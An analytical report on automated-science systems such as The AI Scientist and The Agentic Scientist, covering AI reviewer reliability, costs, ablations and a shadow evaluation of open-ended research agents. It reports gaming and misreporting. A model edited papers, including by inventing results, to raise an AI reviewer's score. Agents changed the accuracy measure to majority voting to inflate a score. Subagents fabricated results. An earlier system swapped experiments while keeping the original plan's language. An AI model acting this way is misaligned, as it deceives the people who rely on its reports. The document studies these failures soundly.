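Five reviews reduce the variance by 80% if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 40% at ρ = 0.5 and 8% at ρ = 0.9. The five reviews here come from one model with one prompt, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If o4-mini tends to overlook a missing baseline, all five reviews sent to the area chair may overlook it.

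**Gaming.** Hatzel and colleagues also tested what happens when an author keeps revising a paper to raise its score from an AI reviewer. The same model reviewed and edited each paper, repeating the cycle ten times. In one setting, it could make only cosmetic changes. In another, it could do anything to get the paper accepted, including inventing results. This editing could work in specific scenarios, and it raised the overall score for 36% of the papers.

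The Automated Reviewer scores The AI Scientist's papers only when they are finished, and the system does not revise them to satisfy it. This makes the scores more trustworthy than they would be if the system were trying to maximize them. Using reviews of finished papers to guide later ideas, as originally planned, would make the scores less trustworthy.

### Scoring AI Scientist systems against each other

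In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) used AI reviewers to compare both versions of The AI Scientist with FARS, CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper. FARS is a commercial system that also automates the whole research process. They gave 15 of its research proposals to The AI Scientist and CycleResearcher, and the matching datasets to Data-to-Paper. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the resulting papers from 1 to 5, along with the 15 papers FARS had written from the same proposals.

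| System | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| CycleResearcher | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data-to-Paper | 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| The AI Scientist, template-based | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gemini and Claude gave the lowest possible score to every paper from either version of The AI Scientist. For one proposal, on how to evaluate AI agents that use the web, the reviewers complained that neither version had made its method concrete enough to test.

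The comparison favored FARS. All the other systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that had done worse than Claude in the team's own runs. The proposals came from FARS, and the researchers chose only those for which FARS had published code and data. FARS also had access to 160 Nvidia chips.

Merging The AI Scientist's papers may have mattered more. Each version wrote three papers per proposal, each on a different idea, and the researchers had a language model combine them into one. The merged paper is likely to be less coherent than any of the originals, so its low score could reflect the merging as much as the research.

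Gemini and Claude ranked the 75 papers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.907, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal cite as evidence that the scores are reliable. GPT-5.4's correlation with each of the other two was only about 0.32. The 0.907 correlation mostly reflects the gap between FARS and the other systems. Of the 60 papers from those other systems, 59 received a 1 from both Gemini and Claude, so there was almost nothing to rank among them.

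The 15 FARS papers are a better test because their scores vary. The rank correlation between Gemini's and Claude's ratings, calculated from the published scores for those papers alone, is about 0.17. Both models rated the FARS papers above the rest, but their rankings within the FARS group were only weakly related.

The scores also don't show whether the template-free version improved on the older, template-based one. GPT-5.4 scored the older version slightly higher, while the scores from Gemini and Claude did not distinguish between the two. No human reviewers scored the papers, so there is no independent way to tell which model's scores were most accurate.

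## What one paper costs

In their August 2024 preprint, Lu and colleagues put the cost per paper at around $10 to $15 for the template-based version, which ran very small experiments with the language models of 2024. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the cost to model calls for coding and writing, which AI companies bill by the amount of text a model reads and produces. They call the cost of computing and automated review negligible.

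### The price for each model

Each model did three runs, working through about fifty ideas on one template in each. A run cost about $250 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, $300 with GPT-4o, $120 with Llama 3.1 405B and $10 with DeepSeek Coder. The table shows the cost per idea and per compiled paper, based on the counts in Yamada and colleagues' 2026 supplement.

| Model | Cost of three runs | Papers | Cost per idea | Cost per paper |
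|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $750 | 81 | $4.90 | $9 |
| GPT-4o | $900 | 43 | $5.80 | $21 |
| DeepSeek Coder | $30 | 79 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $360 | 66 | $2.30 | $5 |

The cost per paper includes the money spent on ideas that failed:

cost per paper = cost per idea / share of ideas that become papers

GPT-4o's papers cost more than Claude's mostly because fewer of its ideas became papers: 28%, compared with 53% of Claude's. GPT-4o cost only a fifth more per idea, but more than twice as much per finished paper.

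A paper costs $7.60 on average across all four models. The average for Claude and GPT-4o together is $13, so the published range fits those two best. The preprint's abstract gives a cost of "less than $15" per paper, but GPT-4o's papers cost more than that on every template.

### Computing time

Each run took about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 96 chip-hours. The published totals cannot include this time at market price. The total for each DeepSeek run was $10, which would be about ten cents per chip-hour even if the model calls were free, and cloud companies charge far more than that for an H100.

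Chip rental prices vary, but at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the computing for one run would cost $192. That is more than the model calls cost for Llama and about three quarters of what they cost for Claude. Divided among the finished papers, computing would add about $7 per paper for Claude or DeepSeek, $9 for Llama and $13 for GPT-4o. The total would then be $16 per paper for Claude and $8 for DeepSeek.

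Lu and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the experiments used little of the chips' capacity, so they would probably have taken about as long on cheaper hardware. A laboratory with idle chips might also reasonably ignore the rental price. But the calculation holds only for tiny experiments, and Lu and colleagues expect that the balance could change with larger ones or in other sciences.

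Automated review was another small expense. In 2024, a review cost $0.25 to $0.50 in model calls. If that price covers only one of the five reviews each paper received, reviewing a paper cost $1.25 to $2.50, several times the cost of writing it with DeepSeek.

### Why the cheapest model may not be the best bargain

DeepSeek finished nearly as many papers as Claude at one twenty-fifth of the cost. Its papers scored slightly lower on average, 2.7 compared with 3.1.

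The comparison changes when somebody has to read the papers. Let g be the cost of generating one paper, h the cost of checking it, and q the share of papers that turn out to be usable. Then

cost per usable paper = (g + h) / q

If checking a paper is free, Claude's papers must be about 24 times as likely to be usable as DeepSeek's for Claude to be the better choice. If checking takes an hour of a researcher's time, at $50, the total per paper is $59 with Claude and $50 with DeepSeek, and Claude's papers need to be only 18% more likely to be usable. An hour is a low estimate for a check that includes the code.

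Nobody has published the share of usable papers for either model, so it is unknown which is the better value. Llama cost more than DeepSeek, and its papers scored much lower. Lu and colleagues did report one practical advantage of using Llama, which was that the other providers often limited how many requests the team could send.

### The human hours

In their independent test of the template-based version, Beel and colleagues paid OpenAI $42 to use GPT-4o, which covered ten new ideas, the experiments, and seven manuscripts with reviews. That is $6 per manuscript, much less than the developers paid per manuscript with GPT-4o, although Beel and colleagues note that their own experiments were simpler. The $42 does not include electricity or time on the university's computing cluster.

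| Human work | Hours | Hours per manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the system | 5 | 0.7 |
| Writing the template | 15 | 2.1 |
| Seed ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results | 10 | 1.4 |

A student's time, excluding installation, comes to $500 at an illustrative $20 an hour. This works out to $71 per manuscript, twelve times the model fee.

Users write a template only once, so another batch of papers from the same template would need much less work per paper. A new topic needs a new template, though. Beel and colleagues expect the job to take less time with practice and more time for more complex experiments.

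They conclude from these hours that the system works roughly 3 to 11 times as fast as a person. They count all seven manuscripts, including the four with wrong or invented numbers. If only the other three count, the work comes to 8.3 hours per manuscript, and the system is only 1.2 to 4.8 times as fast. Even this range favors the system, because a manuscript can draw the wrong conclusion from correct numbers.

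### A run of the template-free version

The supplement's tables of run costs cover only the template-based version. The available prices for the template-free version come from descriptions of Sakana AI's public code. *AI Scientist-v2*, an online guide to the software, lists a few dollars for proposing ideas, $15 to $20 for a run of experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $5 for writing the paper with o1. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a short summary of the same code, gives the same range for the experiments. Both probably rely on the same documentation, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

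A paper that succeeds on the first attempt would therefore cost about $20 to $25, plus its share of the idea stage. That is more than twice the cost of a paper the template-based version produced with Claude. The increase makes sense because the system writes all its code from scratch and can try dozens of variants.

Both descriptions link the $15 to $20 to the choice of model, which suggests that it covers model calls and not chips. The workshop settings allowed up to 57 experiments per run, each lasting at most an hour. If each used one chip, a run could take up to 57 chip-hours, or $114 at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Many programs crash or finish early, so the usual cost is probably far lower. But with all 57 experiments, computing would cost more than the model calls if the average experiment lasted longer than about nine minutes.

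### An estimate for the workshop papers

The team needed many attempts to get the three manuscripts it submitted to the ICLR workshop in 2025. Multiplying the number of attempts by the prices above gives a rough estimate of the model fees:

| Submitted paper | Experiments, at $15–20 each | Write-ups, at $5 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 × $15–20 = $120–160 | 24 × $5 = $120 | $240–280 |
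| Label noise | 6 × $15–20 = $90–120 | 7 × $5 = $35 | $125–155 |
| Pest detection | 16 × $15–20 = $240–320 | 6 × $5 = $30 | $270–350 |
| All three | $450–600 | $185 | $635–785 |

Dividing the total by three gives about $210 to $260 per submitted paper. Generating the 161 ideas would add a few dollars per batch, too little to change this estimate.

The estimate assumes that every attempt was a complete run at full price, though some failed in the first or second stage of the search and should have cost less. But the estimate leaves out chips and any trial runs the team made while developing the system.

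It also leaves out the researchers' time. In its list of author contributions, the *Nature* article credits three researchers with checking the code and reading generated papers to help choose the submissions, and two others with evaluating papers. If judging each of the 30 experiment attempts and 37 drafts took half an hour, the total would be about 34 hours, or $1,700 at $50 an hour, more than twice the estimated model fees. The half hour is a guess, but *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada's abstract for a talk at the same workshop, describes verifying the system's outputs as "time-intensive".

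### PDFs, accepted papers and sound papers

The published $10 to $15 is a price per PDF. A researcher is more likely to want a paper that reviewers would accept, or one with results that other people can rely on. The model fees in the two tests look very different by these measures:

| Measure | Beel and colleagues, template-based | Workshop test, template-free (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Per PDF | $6 | $17–21 |
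| Per paper that passed human review | Not tested | $635–785 |
| Per sound paper | At least $14 | No sound paper to divide by |

The $14 figure for the first test is the $42 in fees divided by the three manuscripts without wrong or invented numbers. The cost per sound manuscript may be higher, because some of those three may have had other serious faults.

In the workshop test, one of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance, so its cost includes all the attempts. By this estimate, the team spent several hundred dollars on model calls, but none of the papers produced a reliable result. About 57% of the high-scoring paper's test set overlapped with its training set, and the two rejected papers' experiments did not support their claims.

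The cost per accepted paper is extremely uncertain because only one paper was accepted, and a second acceptance would have halved it. The workshop also had a lower standard for acceptance than a main conference, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a paper accepted there.

An unsound paper can still suggest further research, and at $10 each, such papers may be good value even if most lead nowhere. But following one up usually costs a researcher much more than $10.

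### Who pays for the checking

Writing a bad paper by hand usually takes weeks, which limits how many such papers reviewers receive. A system that writes one for $20 removes most of that limit. The user pays for the model calls, but if the user submits the paper without checking it, volunteer reviewers have to find its faults. This is harder for them than for the user because they usually see only the PDF.

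The workshop had 40 submissions apart from the team's papers. If the team had sent in all 37 of its drafts, it would have nearly doubled the reviewers' work for an estimated $635 to $785 in model fees. The team avoided this by spending its own time choosing which drafts to submit.

Software could do some of the checking. Lu and colleagues suggest linking the reported results directly to the code, or having an automated verifier try to reproduce them. This might be fairly cheap, since the experiments are small, and it should catch numbers that no program produced. But it would not catch a badly designed experiment. Rerunning the arithmetic paper's code, for example, would create the same overlap between training and test data and produce a similarly misleading accuracy.

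### What falling prices would change

Yamada and colleagues expect the costs of AI systems to keep falling exponentially. Cheaper model calls would reduce the published price of a paper almost in proportion, since that price is mostly for model calls, but they would reduce the full cost, which includes human time, much less. In the test by Beel and colleagues, the fee plus the student's time at $20 an hour comes to about $77 per manuscript. If the model became ten times cheaper, the total would fall to $72.

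Computing is a separate cost that depends on the chips and the size of the experiments. Model calls cost $15 to $20 for up to 57 experiments, or roughly 26 to 35 cents per experiment. Users may also spend their savings on longer searches. In the team's 2026 comparison, papers scored higher when the search had 32 experiments instead of 4. At those prices, the extra 28 experiments would add $7 to $10 in model calls, but could also add up to 28 chip-hours.

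Better models could save more money than cheaper ones. If twice as many papers were sound, each sound paper would cost half as much, including the human checking. The template-free version already removes the 15 hours that Beel and colleagues spent on a template. But a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to find, so each paper would take longer to check. A reviewer can notice a missing figure in seconds, but the team had to read the program and recreate the data to measure the overlap in the arithmetic paper.

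## October 2026: the successor built from coding agents

In October 2026, Sakana AI released The Agentic Scientist, a successor in which coding agents do most of the work. A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that lets the model read and edit files, run commands and see the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples of harnesses. Lange and colleagues also ran the system with two others, Pi and OpenCode.

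By 2026, these agents could edit a whole code repository and fix their own errors, so Sakana AI no longer had to build those abilities itself. The team concentrated on three remaining weaknesses. An agent working alone considers a narrow range of ideas. It also tends to raise a single score in small steps, so it can end up doing little more than tuning hyperparameters. Finally, the earlier versions checked only loosely whether the code tested the idea. In the arithmetic paper that passed workshop review, for instance, the program applied its penalty to the wrong part of the network, and the system did not detect the error.

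### Fixing the measure of success first

Each project starts from a task specification, which contains a simple working program, a program that scores every attempt during the search, and rules about what the agents may change. It can also include a separate program for a final evaluation after the search.

The working program serves the same purpose as the 2024 code template, but the separate scoring programs are new. In the template-free version, the model chose its own metrics and wrote the code to calculate them, and Luo and colleagues found that it often selected experiments by their test scores. A final evaluation on data the search never used prevents this, but it is optional, and some of the system's papers report results on the same benchmark that guided the search.

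Researchers can write the specification themselves or have agents draft it from a short brief. One agent designs the experiment, another reviews the design, and a third writes the programs. Software then tests the programs, and a judging agent checks that they fit the research question and that the two evaluations use different data. Agent drafting works for simple tasks such as packing circles into a space. For larger tasks, the agents may fail to produce a specification the rest of the system can use, so people prepared the five tasks in the main comparison by hand. The 2025 version had eliminated hand-written templates, but serious projects now require similar manual work again.

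### One agent proposes and another tests

In the search, several workers share a fixed number of research cycles. Each worker has its own folder, series of ideas and best program so far. It reads the other workers' conclusions at the start of a cycle and publishes its own at the end. The lines of work stay separate until the search is over, whereas the 2025 tree search, which also ran attempts in parallel, kept only one program at the end of each stage. The software can also periodically archive and clear the shared memory so that old conclusions don't influence every new idea.

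Two agents work in each cycle. The ideation agent can read earlier results but can't run or change anything. It has to write a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, an ordered plan, and a checklist of criteria that the code must meet, which Lange and colleagues call rubrics. The software rejects proposals that lack any of these parts.

The execution agent receives this proposal and has to follow it. It writes variants of the worker's best program, runs them within a fixed number of evaluations, and collects evidence for each item on the checklist. Because a different agent wrote the hypothesis beforehand, the execution agent can't replace it unnoticed when the code is hard to get working. The 2025 system made a similar substitution in its pest-detection paper, where it switched to a simpler experiment but kept the language of the original plan.

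The software then makes two separate decisions. It counts the contract as complete if the attempt passes the whole checklist, and it makes the program the worker's new best if the scoring program accepts it as correct and its score is higher than the previous best. An idea can therefore be tested properly and fail, which is a legitimate scientific result. But a program can also become the new best without passing the checklist, so the checklist doesn't fully protect the search from high scores earned the wrong way.

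### Ablations, analysis and an audited paper

After the search, the software picks the best correct program that any worker produced. An agent compares that program's code with the starting program and proposes baselines and ablations. A second agent rejects any proposal that is irrelevant or impractical, or that changes more than one thing. The 2025 version had no such filter, and one of its published ablations appears to have changed much more than the component under study. The new system can repeat each comparison with several random seeds. It can also run further analyses of the selected program, but it rejects any that would retrain or alter the program.

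The writing agent then produces the manuscript and a map linking each claim to its source. It must take numbers from the saved results and can use summaries only to guide interpretation. In 2025, the writing model worked mainly from another model's summaries, which may be why the label-noise paper reported a wrong calibration error.

Conventional code checks the links, the page limit and whether the file compiles. In every round of revision, an independent agent compares the text with the data and flags overstated conclusions. A separate tool, AutoIllustrate, draws the conceptual diagrams in a format people can edit.

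The literature search has become weaker. Both earlier versions searched the literature before settling on an idea, but The Agentic Scientist has an explicit search only in the writing phase. Lange and colleagues report that the agents often look things up on the web anyway. Even so, an idea may still turn out to be old only after the system has run all the experiments.

### The ALIFE paper, with people steering

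A development version of the system helped produce a paper for the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026. The paper is about error diffusion, an unusual way to train a neural network. Error diffusion broadcasts an error signal to the whole network, and each connection changes according to that signal and the activity at its two ends. This is closer to how neurons might learn than backpropagation, the standard method, which sends the error backward through the network's connections to work out how much each one contributed.

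People chose this direction, the baseline, the benchmarks and the first checklists. One checklist item banned hidden use of backpropagation. Within those limits, the system proposed and tested its own changes. It extended the method from two classes to many, then added several adjustments that made training more stable. The resulting method reached 96.7% accuracy on the MNIST digits and 61.7% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. People then moved the best program to simulated robot control and a video game, and the system adapted the method to both.

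Before submission, people checked the code, tables, figures and every reference. They removed citations that did not support the text and cited the original work on error diffusion, which the system had left out. They also added statistical tests and changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" backpropagation to one that it "performs on par". They inserted text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. These figures understate the human contribution, because replacing a few words can reverse a finding and most of the checking did not change the text.

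The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and ALIFE accepted the paper as a talk at the main conference. The main conference has a higher standard than the workshop where the 2025 version's paper did well, but nobody had edited the text of that paper, so the two results measure different things. The ALIFE paper shows that researchers can get publishable work out of the system when they steer and correct it.

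### What the system did without steering

In the other projects, people defined the task and the scoring, and the system ran the search and wrote the paper on its own.

| Project | What people supplied | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Error diffusion | Direction, baseline, first checklists, benchmarks, verification and edits | Proposed methods, ran experiments, drafted the paper |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A published paper, its code, and a fixed benchmark | 40 iterations, ablations and the paper |
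| Learned optimizer | The training and scoring setup, and a later test on new tasks | 30 iterations and the paper |
| Five-task comparison | Five complete task specifications | 20 iterations and a paper in each of 70 runs |
| Fine-tuning | A working training program and an audit afterwards | 50 iterations of improvements |

Doc-to-LoRA is an existing method that reads a document once and turns it into an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's weights. The model can then answer questions about the document without rereading it. For a long document, the method makes one adapter per chunk and merges them, which can mix up the facts. In the test task, the model had to recall one of up to four numbers hidden in a text of up to 65,536 tokens.

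With Claude Opus 5, the system tried new network designs and training objectives, but accuracy stayed at or below 51.7%. It then used the question to determine which chunk's adapter should dominate the merged result, and accuracy rose to 90.8%. Two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%.

The improvement is far too large to be luck, although the system evaluated each design only once and reported results on the same benchmark it had used to search for designs. The new method's usefulness on other tasks is less certain. It needs the question before it can merge the adapters, while the original merges them in advance. One of the smaller changes also splits the text at the boundaries that the benchmark's data generator uses. Lange and colleagues recommend testing the method beyond this artificial task.

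**A learned optimizer.** CMA-ES is an established algorithm for improving a solution by trial and error. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, sees which ones do best, then moves and reshapes the distribution accordingly. The system's task was to find a better procedure for training a neural network version of such an algorithm. Training used artificial mathematical problems, and the search then scored each candidate on controlling a simulated robot called Ant:

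score = (A_candidate − A_initial) / (A_CMA-ES − A_initial)

Here A is the average, over 2,000 rounds, of the best reward so far. A score of 0 matches the starting program's performance, and a score of 1 matches that of CMA-ES. All four combinations of model and harness scored above 1.

Lange and colleagues selected a design by Claude Opus 5 that keeps a simplified form of CMA-ES and adds three tiny neural networks with 364 parameters in total. The networks can scale the algorithm's own adjustments only by a factor between ½ and 2, so the result stays fairly close to a method that already works.

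According to the system's manuscript, the optimizer might not transfer well to other tasks, so the team tested it on seven control tasks that the search had not used. The table gives the mean final reward over 16 random seeds, with standard errors. Higher rewards are better.

| Task | CMA-ES | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −17.0 ± 0.9 | −9.2 ± 0.4 |
| Humanoid | 4,369 ± 106 | 4,683 ± 187 |
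| Walker2d | 1,700 ± 43 | 1,770 ± 43 |
| Fetch | 9.89 ± 0.11 | 9.90 ± 0.13 |
| UR5e | 16.20 ± 0.23 | 16.04 ± 0.18 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,705 ± 20 | 3,449 ± 112 |
| Hopper | 1,464 ± 36 | 861 ± 40 |

Lange and colleagues report that the new optimizer matches or exceeds CMA-ES on five of the seven tasks, counting UR5e as a match. But when each difference is divided by its combined standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²), the new optimizer is clearly better only on Reacher, by more than seven standard errors. It is clearly worse on Hopper, by 11, and probably worse on HalfCheetah, by about two. The other four differences are all smaller than 1.5 standard errors, so they could easily be chance. Overall, the optimizer is roughly as good as CMA-ES, which is a respectable result for an algorithm that software designed. Sakana AI has added it to evosax, a public library of optimizers.

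The largest comparison tested 14 combinations of model and harness on five tasks, for a total of 70 runs. Lange and colleagues state the budgets in chips and minutes per search iteration. The last column describes the paper that the Automated Reviewer scored highest on each task.

| Task | Limit per iteration | Result of the top-scoring paper |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how to train networks | 2 H100s, 150 min | Near chance on the final dataset |
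| Predicting frames of the game Pong | 4 H100s, 180 min | Error down 49% from a reference model |
| Sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of a model | 2 H100s, 60 min | Error down 29–54%, but fitting took about 40 times as long |
| Predictions from tables of data | 4 H100s, 150 min | Balanced accuracy up from 0.606 to 0.778, plain accuracy down from 0.781 to 0.766 |
| Tuning hyperparameters | 8 processor cores, 30 min | Strongest gains on problems with mixed types of setting |

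Several of these results have serious drawbacks. The new autoencoder, for example, did worse on a measure of how well its features could be manipulated separately, so it may not be a better tool for understanding models. These are the best-reviewed papers, so the average paper is probably weaker.

At the stated limits, 20 iterations of the Pong task would take up to 240 H100-hours. That would cost $480, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding any model fees. A template-free run in 2025 needed at most about 57 chip-hours. By the same calculation, all 70 runs could have used about 8,100 H100-hours, which would cost about $16,000.

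Runs with better final performance also tended to get better scores from the Automated Reviewer, with a correlation of 0.44 after adjusting for the task. This is some evidence that the scores reflect more than good prose. But a stronger model is likely to write both better code and better prose, which would produce a correlation even if the scores depended only on the prose.

### Taking the system apart

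Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomy depends on both the model and the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. They varied several parts of this layer, mostly in tests on a program that fine-tunes a small language model to solve mathematics problems. The best run raised accuracy on the validation set from 52.7% to 71.9%. On a test set not used in the search, the best program reached 68.0%, compared with 47.8% for the original. The agents achieved this mainly by combining published techniques rather than inventing new ones.

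| What the team varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| One, two or four workers | Two workers reached one worker's best score in less than half the time, and four brought no further benefit |
| Shared memory on or off | Sharing sped up the search, but the final scores did not differ significantly |
| Coding agent | Kimi K3 in Pi about matched Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code at a quarter of the model fees |
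| Harness, with the same model (five-task comparison) | No harness was consistently best |
| Strictness of the checklist (error diffusion) | The loosest version led to a program that did not use the required method |

These results support a weaker conclusion than the one the team draws. Two workers and a shared memory saved time, but the evidence that they produced better programs is thin because each setting was run only three times. The published comparisons also leave out the most direct test of what the orchestration layer contributes, which would be to run one coding agent without it on the same budget.

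The checklist experiment is the most informative. When the checklist did not explicitly ban backpropagation, the system got 96.9% on MNIST without implementing error diffusion. With an explicit ban, it implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6%. A much more detailed checklist pushed the search towards one particular form of error diffusion, which reached 97.1%. These differences in accuracy are small, but the checklist without the ban would have led to a paper about a method the program did not use.

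A checklist can also catch only the problems its author anticipated. In two of the three fine-tuning runs with Pi, the agent changed the accuracy measure from one attempt per problem to a majority vote over several attempts, which raises the score without any better training. The instructions called for improvements to training but did not require the measurement to stay fixed. Neither the scoring program nor the checklist caught the change, and people found it only when they read the code afterwards.

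Codex had the opposite problem. It followed the instructions so literally that it never tuned hyperparameters after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress.

### Two unpublished questions

All the autonomous projects gave the agents a score to improve. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) tested agents on questions without a score. It used a different system, Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw.

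Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result. The agent could not have seen the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem. The method also avoids a weakness of tests like the 2025 workshop submission, where developers can produce many papers and report only the successes.

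The first question was whether researchers can break down a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behavior, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to detect drops in the model's accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers.

Each agent had $3,000 in credits for model calls, further credits for graphics chips, and six days, including a 24-hour extension. People fixed a bug in the harness, granted the extension and asked for a more readable final draft, but did not help with the research.

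The persona paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Both reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken rented machines and wrote literature reviews that impressed the original authors. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had predicted what would go wrong expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

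The agents also started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas. They then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave them up too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never returned to exploring, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage for detecting such failures. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

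The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents' own blind reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. They also ignored the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review. Each agent used less than half of its model credits, even though its paper still needed work.

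Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They coauthored the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the verdicts were not close, and the agents' own reviewer agreed that the papers were not good enough.

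In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team uses Amdahl's law to explain why the remaining weaknesses matter. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if agents speed up the work they do by a factor of s = 100, the whole project goes only about twice as fast when they can do half the work, and nine times as fast when they can do 90% of it. Excellent engineering therefore speeds up a project only to a limited extent while people still have to judge which experiments are worth running.

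### Would a stricter harness have helped?

Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist who now works at the startup Recursive Superintelligence, thinks the agents had too few guardrails. He says a stricter harness, like The AI Scientist's, would easily have solved some of the problems. His comments appear in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* news story. In the same story, Sayash Kapoor replied that the team had tried to give the AI a fair chance and was still working on its scaffold, the instructions and checks around the agent.

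Lu is probably right about the simpler failures. The Agentic Scientist uses conventional code to enforce a page limit. It also runs a set number of research cycles, so an agent cannot decide after five hours that it has explored enough. Each cycle begins with a written contract, which should make agents less likely to forget instructions over several days.

But Kirgis and colleagues had already tried a version of this remedy. They repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, adding a loop that restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped before its budget ran out. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but the experiments were still too small and the paper still made no new contribution.

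Sakana's ablations support Lu's argument on one point, because the explicit ban on backpropagation kept the agents working on the right method, which extra time could not have guaranteed. But the ablations give little reason to expect stricter rules to improve an agent's judgment. The strictest checklist did slightly worse than the moderate one, and Codex made less progress because it followed its instructions too narrowly.

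The two projects also gave their agents different jobs. In Sakana's autonomous runs, people had already chosen the data, the baseline and the measure of success. These are the kinds of choices that the original authors criticized most in the papers by Kirgis's agents. The Agentic Scientist would have to make them in its task-drafting stage, which Lange and colleagues describe as unreliable for larger projects. They list a task on shifting tabular data, a subject close to the alarm paper's, as one where drafting may fail.
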